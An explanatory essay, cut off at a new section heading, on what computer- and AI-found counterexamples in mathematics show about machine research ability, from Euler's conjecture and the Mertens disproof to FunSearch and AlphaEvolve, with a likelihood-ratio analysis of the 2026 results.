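# What Machine-Found Counterexamples in Mathematics Show About AI Research Ability

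## What is a machine-found counterexample, and what might it be evidence of?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general statement is false, and a machine-found counterexample is one that a computer program produced. Computers have refuted conjectures since the 1960s, and in 2026 general-purpose AI models began to refute famous ones. OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can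 be reversed. Several independent mathematicians verified the counterexample, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026).

Some people read machine-found counterexamples as signs that AI can do research by itself, including the research that produces better AI. Others see them as the product of fast search over problems that people chose and framed.

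### A pattern that holds forty times

When n = 0, the expression n² + n + 41 equals 41, which is prime because the only whole numbers that divide it are 1 and itself. The next values, 43, 47 and 53, are also prime. Leonhard Euler, who preferred the equivalent form x² − x + 41, remarked in a letter to Johann Bernoulli III that the first 40 terms are all prime. *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, 2024) lists all forty, ending with 1,601 at n = 39.

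Someone who had seen only that list might conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. This is a universal statement, meaning one that says every object of some kind has a certain property. The conjecture is false because n = 40 gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41, which is not prime. The number 40 is therefore a counterexample.

One failure refuted the statement, although forty successes had not proved it, because the negation of "every x has property P" is "some x lacks property P", and a single example establishes that. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, meaning that a curve without breaks has a well-defined slope everywhere. The absolute value function |x| refutes the claim because it has no breaks but has a corner at zero, where it has no well-defined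 slope.

A universal statement is false even if it fails only rarely. From n = 40 to n = 100, Euler's polynomial gives only fourteen values that are not prime, and the non-primes do not outnumber the primes for good until n reaches 2,383. Someone testing small values at random would mostly see confirmation. Conjectures do arise from this kind of evidence. Heffernan and his co-authors searched by computer for values of the polynomial that are exact fifth, seventh, ninth or eleventh powers. They found none for n up to a million and conjectured that no value is ever an odd power greater than the third, a claim that a single n could also disprove.

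Mathematicians can also refute a statement with a recipe for counterexamples. If n = 40 + k², then n² + n + 41 factors as (k² − k + 41) × (k² + k + 41) for every whole number k. With k = 1 this gives 41 × 43, and with k = 2 it gives 43 × 47. Such a recipe is a construction, which means an object, or a way to make a family of objects, that has some required property or beats a known record. Refuting the toy conjecture doesn't require a family, since 40 alone is a counterexample, but refuting the unit distance conjecture does. Erdős's claim concerned how fast the number of unit distances can grow as the number of points grows, and no single finite set of points can contradict a claim about growth. OpenAI's model therefore had to supply infinitely many point sets, with a proof that they contain enough unit distances. The Jacobian counterexample, by contrast, is a single map, short enough to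 fit in a social media post.

### Hard to find, easy to check

At n = 244, the polynomial gives 59,821. To find out whether that number is prime, someone could try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 37 primes don't divide it evenly, but the 38th, 163, does. Anyone who is given the factors 163 and 367 can confirm that 59,821 is not prime with one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, which is data that lets others confirm a result by routine calculation without repeating the search.

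Finding a counterexample can be far harder than checking one. A mathematician looking for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has to search among infinitely many polynomial maps, nearly all of them useless. A mathematician checking Alpöge's map only has to calculate its Jacobian determinant, confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant, and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. Alpöge posted the map on 20 July 2026, and computer verifications appeared the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its own independent verification to 21 July.

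Some refutations are harder to confirm. The unit distance result rests on a long argument from algebraic number theory, and a group of outside mathematicians had to check the proof. How much work a check takes depends on the object and on the statement it is supposed to refute.

If a test can quickly reject wrong candidates, a program can propose a million of them and still end with a correct result. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* gives this kind of rigorous, automatic verification as a reason why AI researchers like to test their systems on mathematics.

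### The software involved

Three kinds of software recur in this subject. The first is the large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can follow instructions and work through long problems in writing. In mathematics, it can propose an object, write a program to search for one, or write a proof, and any of these may be wrong.

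A scoring function is a program that gives each candidate a number for how close it comes to the goal, so that a search can keep the better candidates and vary them. If a conjecture puts an upper bound on some quantity, that quantity is an obvious score. Euler's polynomial has no such obvious score, since 1,601 is no closer to being composite than 41 is.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language to determine whether it establishes the formal statement. People must still judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind.

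Li and his colleagues use all three. They start from a theorem with a known proof, for example one in which two hypotheses together imply a conclusion. They delete one hypothesis and look for an object that satisfies the other but breaks the conclusion. One language model proposes the object, another writes a formal proof that it works, and Lean accepts or rejects the proof. On hard problems nearly every attempt fails, which gives the models little to learn from, so the researchers added partial credit. A counterexample has to violate the deleted hypothesis, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A proof of that violation therefore gets some credit even when the rest is missing. After the model was trained on about 575,000 problems made this way, its success rate on a single attempt was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest rival.

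That system is a clear case of guided search, because people chose the problems, the form of the candidates and the test of success. In autonomous research, the machine makes most of the choices a researcher makes, from the approach to the final check. The term "machine-found" covers both kinds of work and the cases in between.

### What OpenAI inferred, and why Blumberg was unmoved

OpenAI placed its unit distance result near the autonomous end. In its announcement, the company described the model as a general-purpose one, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem, and called the result the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. It argued that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant areas of knowledge and produce work that survives expert scrutiny has abilities that are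 also useful in biology, engineering and medicine. It expected that AI would soon do a substantial share of the creative work in research, "most importantly AI research itself", but added that people still choose the problems that matter, interpret the results and decide what to pursue next.

Andrew Blumberg, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Columbia University, was much less impressed by the Jacobian counterexample. He had already tested what AI can do. Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) describes his part in a team that gave several language models ten problems whose solutions the team had kept off the internet. He told Mashable that the counterexample did not make him update his priors about what AI can and cannot do. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes him from that interview as calling it "exactly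 the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do". He said that there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines.

OpenAI and Blumberg were talking about different results, so they do not directly contradict each other. Blumberg had already expected AI to be this capable, but he also questioned the result's mathematical value. If Moses came down with a tablet saying that cancer can be cured, he asked, would anyone care? People want to learn something from the answer, and a bare counterexample shows little about why the conjecture fails. That may be a fair complaint about the result, but it doesn't measure how hard the counterexample was to find. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that the result did not come from a one-line prompt and that a search like this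 takes real insight, which leaves open whose insight it was.

Blumberg also ranked a single counterexample well below a proof of the conjecture. That contrast soon became outdated as a description of what AI can do, because in November 2026 Alpöge, working with AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The ranking is still relevant to how much a counterexample can show on its own.

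### Three hypotheses

A result like the Jacobian counterexample might support any of three claims about the machine that produced it. The search hypothesis is that, given a problem and a way to recognise success, the machine finds objects that people have missed. The mathematician hypothesis is that it does mathematical research by itself, which includes deciding whether to try to prove or disprove a statement, choosing the tools, and noticing when a line of work is hopeless. The automation hypothesis is that it could automate AI research, improving AI systems with little or no human direction.

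The two 2026 results do not bear equally on these claims. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) attributes the Jacobian counterexample to a mixture of learned intuition and extensive computational search. According to the same essay, most mathematicians working on the unit distance problem expected the known arrangement of points to be about as good as possible, so they mostly tried to prove the conjecture. The essay adds that a number theorist who had set out to refute it would probably have succeeded, but number theorists had no particular reason to look. If so, part of the achievement was choosing to try to refute the conjecture, and to do so with tools from another field. The mathematician hypothesis is about choices of this kind, though they are still little evidence of an ability to run experiments on AI systems.

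### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move anyone towards a hypothesis. It is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, it enters as a multiplier:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky (2016) gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. In a group of patients, one is sick for every four who are healthy, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. After a positive test, the odds of sickness are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick, because most patients are healthy and healthy patients often test positive too.

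A counterexample can be weak evidence for the automation hypothesis in the same way. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a machine that searches well has a 50% chance of refuting some famous conjecture and a machine that searches badly has a 1% chance. A refutation then favours the search hypothesis by a ratio of 50. Suppose also that any machine able to automate AI research would search well, and that success on the conjecture depends only on search. The ratio for the automation hypothesis then depends on how many machines that could *not* automate AI research would still search well. If 80% would, a machine that could not automate AI research has a 40.2% chance of refuting the conjecture (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1%), and the ratio is only about 1.24 (50 ÷ 40.2). If 10% would, the ratio rises to about 8.5.

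These terms describe much of the disagreement. Blumberg thinks that machines can search through polynomials whether or not they can do much else, which makes the percentage high and the ratio close to 1. OpenAI argues that success depends on more than search. If refuting the unit distance conjecture took coherent reasoning and a connection between distant fields, and AI research needs the same abilities, the result is stronger evidence of research ability.

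People who begin with different odds can still agree on a likelihood ratio. *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* (Joyce 2003) points out that the ratio stays the same when only the prior probability changes. But people have to agree on how probable the result is under each hypothesis. That is difficult here because "this machine could not automate AI research" covers many machines, from poor searchers to superb mathematicians. Someone who thinks mostly of the poor searchers will find a counterexample far more impressive than Blumberg did.

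The ratio also depends on stating the observation correctly. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced a success on one of the best known. Suppose a machine tries a hundred problems independently, with a 1% chance of solving each. It has about a 63% chance of solving at least one. A machine with a 50% chance on each is practically certain to solve at least one. If the public learns only that the machine solved at least one, the ratio of 50 in favour of the search hypothesis falls to about 1.6. This distortion from reporting successes and leaving out failures is called a selection effect, and correcting for it requires knowing how many attempts failed.

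## What did computers refute before machine learning, and why did mathematicians accept it?

Sixty years before the Jacobian counterexample, a computer search refuted a conjecture of Euler's. Euler had proposed that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. For cubes he was right, since two cubes never add up to a cube. For fifth powers he was wrong. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's conjecture on sums of like powers*, needed only two sentences to report what a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its day, had turned up:

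27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check this by hand. The four terms on the left are 14,348,907, 4,182,119,424, 16,105,100,000 and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which equals 144⁵.

People came up with the conjecture, decided to look for a counterexample among fifth powers, and set the form of the candidates and the test, while the machine provided the speed. There are about 18 million ways to pick four positive whole numbers below 144, allowing repeats, and, as with Euler's polynomial, no obvious scoring function narrows them down.

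Lander and Parkin also stated that theirs is the smallest sum of this kind, but the equation doesn't prove that. Confirming it requires going through all the smaller cases again, which is easy on a modern laptop but is a different sort of check from adding up four numbers.

### A disproof without a counterexample

The Mertens conjecture concerns a function M(x), which is calculated from the whole numbers up to x that are not divisible by any square greater than 1. M(x) is how many of these numbers have an even number of prime factors, minus how many have an odd number. Up to 10, the numbers 1, 6 and 10 have an even number (1 has none) and 2, 3, 5 and 7 have an odd number, so M(10) = 3 − 4 = −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens published a 50-page table of M(x) for x up to 10,000 and judged it very probable that M(x) stays between −√x and √x for every x above 1. Mathematicians cared because the conjecture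 would have implied the Riemann hypothesis.

Tables turned out to be poor evidence. R. D. von Sterneck extended the count to 5 million and proposed a band half as wide for every x above 200. Past 200, M(x) first exceeds the upper limit of the narrower band at x = 7,725,030,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and the limit is about 43,946.1. Mertens's own band held for every value that anyone computed.

The better reason for doubt came from theory. When M(x)/√x is plotted against the logarithm of x, the curve is a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros encode the distribution of the primes. This formula assumes the Riemann hypothesis, which is safe here because the Mertens conjecture implies it. In 1942 Albert Ingham pointed out that, unless unlikely arithmetic relations tie the frequencies together, there are places where as many waves as one likes peak almost together,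 and their heights then add up to more than any fixed bound. Most experts concluded that the conjecture was probably false.

Ingham also showed how to turn the idea into a proof. He replaced the infinite sum with a smoothed sum of finitely many waves. If the smoothed sum exceeds 1 at even one position, then M(x) exceeds √x for infinitely many x. Robert Spira looked for such a position by evaluating the sum at many positions, and the largest value he found was 0.5355. Wolfgang Jurkat and Alexander Peyerimhoff invented an algorithm for lining up the largest waves, ran it on a programmable desk calculator and reached 0.779. Herman te Riele ran an improved version for several hundred hours on a fast computer and reached 0.860. He concluded that this method was unlikely to reach 1 on the machines of the time.

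Odlyzko and te Riele got to 1.06 in *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985). They had calculated that 70 of the waves have heights adding up to about 1.08, so a disproof was possible if nearly all of that height could come together at one position. If the frequencies behave like random numbers, the first suitable position is around 10⁷⁰ on the logarithmic scale, which is too far to reach by trying positions one by one. They instead rewrote the problem as one about a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, in which a short vector of a certain form gives a position where the waves line up. To find such a vector, they used a fast algorithm that Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász had recently published, which worked on this lattice although it was not guaranteed to.

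The computing was modest. Te Riele calculated the first 2,000 zeros to more than 100 decimal places in Amsterdam, in about 40 hours. Odlyzko ran the lattice algorithm for about 10 hours on a Cray-1 in New Jersey. Of the 21 positions they tested, one gave the value above 1.06 and another gave one below −1.009, so M(x) leaves the band on both sides.

Nobody has directly observed a counterexample to the Mertens conjecture. The positions correspond to values of x near e raised to the power 10⁶⁵, far too large for any method of calculating M(x) directly. Better lattice algorithms have since lowered the limit. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) proves that the smallest counterexample lies below about e raised to the power 1.96 × 10¹⁹, which still has more than eight quintillion digits.

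Odlyzko and te Riele wrote that the lattice algorithm, not faster computers, had made the difference, since they had used much less computer time than te Riele's earlier attempt. Te Riele (1985), in *Some Historical and other Notes about the Mertens Conjecture*, complained that newspapers had paid too little attention to the algorithm's "vital role".

### Splitting the numbers up to 7,825

A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible. Such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

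The number of ways to split 7,825 numbers into two groups has more than 2,300 digits, so no computer can try them all. Heule and his colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds a way to satisfy them all or shows that none exists. They gave each number a variable for its group and each triple two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5, the conditions are that at least one of the numbers is in the first group and at least one is in the second.

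Next they dropped every triple containing a number that occurs in no other triple, because that number can always go in whichever group keeps the triple split between the two. Repeating this cut the problem from 6,494 variables to 3,745. They also put the number 2,520 in the first group, which loses nothing because the groups are interchangeable.

Then they divided the problem into a million cases, each of which assigns between 12 and 49 numbers to groups, and divided those into billions of smaller ones. The program chooses which number to split on by tentatively placing a number in a group and measuring how strongly that constrains the rest. The rule for weighing those constraints has several constants. Heule and his colleagues estimated that the job would take about 300,000 hours of processor time with the standard values. They adjusted the constants by hand and brought it down to 35,000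 hours, or about two days on 800 processor cores.

The number 7,825 is the breaking point because it completes a triple whichever group it joins. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other, and both 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² equal 7,825². Anyone can check the two equations, but only the computation shows that every valid split places those four numbers this way.

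### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians readily accepted the counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers, but they needed persuading about proofs that depend on a computer checking every case. The first famous proof of this kind was of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that neighbouring regions differ. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) traces the question to Francis Guthrie, who was colouring a map of counties in 1852. Human proofs of the theorem had a poor record. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the first one appeared in 1879 and stood for 11 years before it turned out to be wrong.

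In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that no map needs more than four colours. If some maps needed five, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken listed 1,936 configurations (small arrangements of neighbouring regions), later cut to 1,476, at least one of which this smallest map would have to contain. A computer then confirmed that every configuration on the list was reducible, meaning that a map containing it can be four-coloured by starting from a four-colouring of a smaller map. Any map smaller than the smallest counterexample can be four-coloured, so a counterexample that contained a reducible configuration could be four-coloured too. The smallest counterexample therefore cannot contain any configuration on the list, which contradicts the proof that it must contain at least one.

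The announced version of the proof had errors, which Appel and Haken corrected. *Colorful Mathematics*, an AMS feature, notes that such errors are normal in a complex proof but that the use of a computer added to the discomfort. Appel told UNH Magazine that in the 1970s, other mathematicians thought people who enjoyed computers were "doing something non-mathematical or suspect".

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko put the objection most carefully, in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979). He argued that a proof should be convincing, open to formal treatment and surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it. Nobody could do this for the four-color proof, he argued, because the computer's work left a gap that was filled by the result of a well-designed experiment. Calling the result a theorem therefore changed the meaning of "theorem" and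 "proof". Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Students fail to follow many proofs, but nobody rejects the proofs for that reason.

Tymoczko's objection contains two separate complaints. One is that the program might have a bug, so the theorem might be false. The other is that nobody learns anything from a proof they can't read. William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) argues that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof and reflected a "continuing desire for human understanding".

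Later work on the theorem mostly supports Thurston. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof, still by computer, with 633 configurations in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997). In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. He proved inside Coq that the case-checking program was correct, so the whole argument rested on Coq's own small checking core. If bugs had been the only worry, work on new proofs could have stopped there, but mathematicians continued for reasons other than finding out whether the theorem is true. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, gave another proof with 2,822 configurations, all reducible in a stricter sense. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) shows that the number of places where a map can be reduced grows in proportion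 to its size, which yields a much faster way to colour it.

### The Kepler conjecture

The doubts about correctness were serious for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes their proof as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not certify all of the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue.

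The referees had tried to survey a proof of the kind that Tymoczko said nobody could survey, and they stopped from exhaustion without finding a fatal mistake. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes the finished proof, which was written in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Its main statement reduces the conjecture to three heavy calculations. One processor can check that statement in about five hours, and the project verified the calculations separately.

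The formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. He compares this with AI systems, which have begun to read ordinary proofs and write the formal versions themselves. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean that its system had produced in 11 days.

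Nobody is going to read 13 million lines either, so people need to examine the checker and the statement at the top. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, reports that Lean had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let the software accept a false statement. The post recommends further tests before anyone relies on Lean code that an AI wrote, even when nobody disputes that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% came with some Lean code. Three of the 722 have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code. This is consistent with formal checks catching such errors, but three retractions are too few to show much.

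### What a checker has to do

The same method produced both halves of Heule and his colleagues' theorem, but one half is much harder to check than the other. A computer can check a split of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second. Confirming that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be split requires a proof that covers every case, which takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and his colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild that proof.

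| Result | What the checker gets | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's conjecture is false | Five whole numbers | A few minutes of arithmetic |
| The Mertens conjecture is false | A position and 2,000 zeros | One long sum, plus Ingham's theorem |
| 1 to 7,824 can be split | A group for each number | About a second of computing |
| 1 to 7,825 cannot be split | A 68-gigabyte file | About 29,000 hours of processor time |
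| The Kepler conjecture is true | A long text and three bodies of code | Years of refereeing, then 20 work-years |

The difference comes from logic and has little to do with computers. One example is enough to show that a split exists, but a proof that none exists has to rule out every possible split. A counterexample that is a single explicit object usually comes with a short certificate, so Tymoczko's objection doesn't arise. It doesn't matter whether the program that found 27, 84, 110, 133 and 144 had bugs, or whether anyone could follow its steps, because the numbers can be checked directly. The Mertens disproof is an intermediate case. A checker doesn't have to repeat the search for the position, but does have to understand why a large value there disproves the conjecture.

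Exhaustive computations are too long for people to check by hand, so mathematicians need another reason to trust them. For the Pythagorean triples problem, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second verification, using a checker that had been formally proved correct. The checker confirmed in 12 minutes that the million cases cover every possibility, then took 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that every case fails. The result still depends on whether the original conditions state the problem correctly, but the program that wrote them is only 19 lines long, so a person can read and check it.

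None of this answers the complaint about understanding. Heule and his colleagues called proofs from SAT solvers "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede make the same complaint about the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, arguing that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight. By that standard a short certificate is no better than a long computation, and Blumberg made this complaint about the Jacobian counterexample. Mathematicians accepted the sum of fifth powers because they could see that it was true, whether or not it taught them anything.

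### Was it fair to give the programs no credit?

Accepting a result also did not imply anything about the ability of the program behind it. Lander and Parkin mention the CDC 6600 only as the machine on which they ran a search. Odlyzko and te Riele credit an algorithm and the people who devised it. Heule and his colleagues call their theorem a success for automated theorem proving because nobody had known whether a breaking point existed, but they say that Heule developed the framework and its special rules. Appel and Haken came closest to praising a program as a colleague, writing that after two years of improvements their program began to surprise them with strategies cleverer than those they would have tried by hand.

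In both the Mertens and Pythagorean triples computations, the human contribution is large enough to measure. Te Riele moved the older Mertens algorithm from a desk calculator to a fast computer, made some improvements, and raised the bound from 0.779 to 0.860. Changing the method to the lattice algorithm then took him and Odlyzko past 1 with far less computer time, which disproved the conjecture. For the Pythagorean triples, adjusting a few constants by hand cut the computing by almost nine-tenths.

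The Mertens work also involved a good deal of pruning, or dropping unpromising lines of attack before spending much effort on them. Odlyzko and te Riele considered computing M(x) until it left the band, but rejected that because they expected no counterexample below 10²⁰ and perhaps none below 10³⁰. They estimated that another route, ruling out each of about 10¹⁰⁷ possible relations among the zeros, would take at least 10⁵⁴ operations, and they could hope to perform 10¹⁵ at most. The mathematician hypothesis is about these judgements, and the programs made none of them. The three programs didn't pick their own problems either, although a program called Graffiti was generating conjectures for people to work on by the 1980s.

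However, if every choice a program makes counts as its programmer's choice, no program could ever earn credit. The solver's choice of which number to branch on resembles a mathematician's choice of how to divide a proof into cases, and it made that choice a great many times without help. Some of the software was also general-purpose. Glucose, the SAT solver that closed the cases, ran on its default settings, and engineers use solvers of this kind to verify computer hardware. The programs therefore made tactical choices, though people still made the strategic ones.

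The verdict was therefore fair, mainly because people knew how the programs worked. Anyone could read a description of Lander and Parkin's method and see that a machine with no research ability would have found the same four numbers. The refutation was about equally probable whether or not the machine had research ability, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and the result was no evidence for the mathematician hypothesis. People couldn't have judged this from the equation alone, because it would have looked the same if a mathematician had reached it by a new idea. With a language model, nobody writes the method down beforehand, so people have to use records of the search and users' accounts of what they told the model to work out which choices it made.

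## What do learned search systems find, and what do people supply?

Lander and Parkin fixed their search method in advance, and a near miss had no effect on what the program tried next. In a learned search, the scores of earlier candidates change later proposals. People first choose a scoring function and an encoding, which is a standard way of writing each candidate down. The computer then repeats a loop in which a trained model proposes a batch of candidates, the scoring function grades them, and the program keeps the best few to influence the next batch. Some systems adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it produces candidates like those kept more often. Others leave the weights alone and put the best candidates into a language model's next prompt.

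### A graph as 171 bits

Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, adjusted the weights. His candidates were graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and lines (edges) that join some pairs of them. One conjecture that he attacked concerns two numbers. The matching number μ is the most edges anyone can pick from the graph without two of them sharing a vertex. To find the largest eigenvalue λ of a connected graph, give every vertex a positive number so that the numbers on its neighbours add up to λ times its own. Only one value of λ makes this possible. The conjecture says that every connected graph with n vertices, for n of at least 3, satisfies

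λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

A star, which has one hub and n − 1 leaves, has λ = √(n − 1) and μ = 1, so its total equals the bound. The conjecture is therefore that no connected graph with n vertices has a lower total than the star.

Nineteen vertices form 171 pairs, so Wagner wrote each 19-vertex graph as a string of 171 bits, with 1 for an edge and 0 for no edge. There are about 3 × 10⁵¹ such strings. His network takes the bits chosen so far and outputs a probability that the next bit is 1. The program draws the bit at random with that probability, feeds the longer string back in, and repeats until all 171 bits are chosen. The scoring function calculates λ + μ only after the last bit, and the search tries to make this sum as small as possible.

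In each round, the program generates many graphs and discards all but the best few per cent. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the choices in the surviving graphs slightly more probable. This adjustment reduces the cross-entropy, a measure of the gap between the network's probabilities and those choices, which gives the cross-entropy method its name. The very best graphs also stay in the pool for later rounds.

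The network started with no information about graphs or the conjecture. Its graphs soon became sparse, then turned into trees (connected graphs without closed loops), and then became more compact. After about 5,000 rounds, the average total for the best tenth of its graphs fell below the conjectured bound. A run typically took a few hours on an ordinary PC.

The resulting graph has two hubs, each with eight leaves of its own, and one vertex joined to both hubs. Anyone can check it by hand. If each hub has the value √10, each leaf 1 and the shared vertex 2, then the values of any vertex's neighbours add up to √10 times its own value: √10 for a leaf, 8 + 2 = 10 for a hub and 2√10 for the shared vertex. So λ = √10. Every edge touches a hub, so μ = 2. λ + μ is therefore about 5.16, below the bound of about 5.24 for 19 vertices.

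A mathematician named Stevanović had already disproved the conjecture with a 600-vertex graph, as Wagner learned after finding his own. The conjecture itself came from AutoGraphiX, a program that proposes relations between properties of graphs. It also fails at 18 vertices, although Wagner wrote that it appears to be true up to that size. Removing one leaf from his graph leaves 18 vertices and a λ of about 3.101 (λ² is the larger solution of (s − 8)(s − 9) = 1). The total is then about 5.101, below the bound of about 5.123. When a search like this finds no counterexample at a given size, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

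Wagner then changed only the scoring function and ran the same program on a conjecture of Aouchiche and Hansen, which says that a certain quantity calculated from the distances in a graph is always positive. After a few days on 30-vertex graphs, the program had found no counterexample, and its lowest value was about 0.4. But Wagner noticed that the best graphs all had nearly the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle. He enlarged that shape himself and reached a negative value with 203 vertices. Encoding a graph of that size would have taken 20,503 bits, compared with 435 for the graphs the network was drawing.

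### Programs instead of objects

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used the same loop but searched for programs. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. In dimension 8, the points are the 6,561 lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3, and a cap set is a set of points that contains no line. The 256 points that use only 0 and 1 are a simple example. FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

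The language model wrote a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than listing the points of the set itself. A program written by people then went through the points in order of priority, adding each one to the set unless it completed a line. The function's score was the size of the final set. The result is easy to check because any two points determine the only third point that could complete a line with them. A checker has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set, that this third point is not also in the set.

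FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, which shows that the maximum is at least 512 but does not rule out a larger set. Chen and Jiang (2026) therefore overstate the result when they write in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that FunSearch solved the cap set problem.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why searching for programs that produce mathematical objects can be worthwhile, even though a call to a language model takes far more computation than adding an edge to a graph. Many of the best objects have short descriptions as code, which many mediocre ones lack. The paper's example is the search for a 50-vertex graph with as many edges as possible and no loops of three or four edges. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, and many different short programs produce it. A search that changes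 one edge at a time can get stuck at an irregular graph that no single change improves, while a search through short programs may never come across that graph.

AlphaEvolve (2025), the successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole files of code, and Google has also used it to speed up parts of its own AI engineering. Georgiev and colleagues compare the two systems. FunSearch evolved a function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small language model, and did no better with a larger one. AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and benefits from the best models available. Since a larger model did not help FunSearch, its success was weak evidence about what its language model could do. This argument is less convincing for AlphaEvolve.

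*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists two of AlphaEvolve's first results, on matrix multiplication and on kissing numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which also works when each entry is a block of a larger matrix. DeepMind had worked on the same problem earlier with AlphaTensor. According to Chen and Jiang, AlphaTensor treats the search as a game in which each move is one multiplication and fewer moves earn a better score.

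The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for discs in the plane and 12 for balls in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. Georgiev and colleagues report that by November 2025, about six months after Google announced AlphaEvolve, other work had improved on some of its first results.

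### Sixty-seven problems

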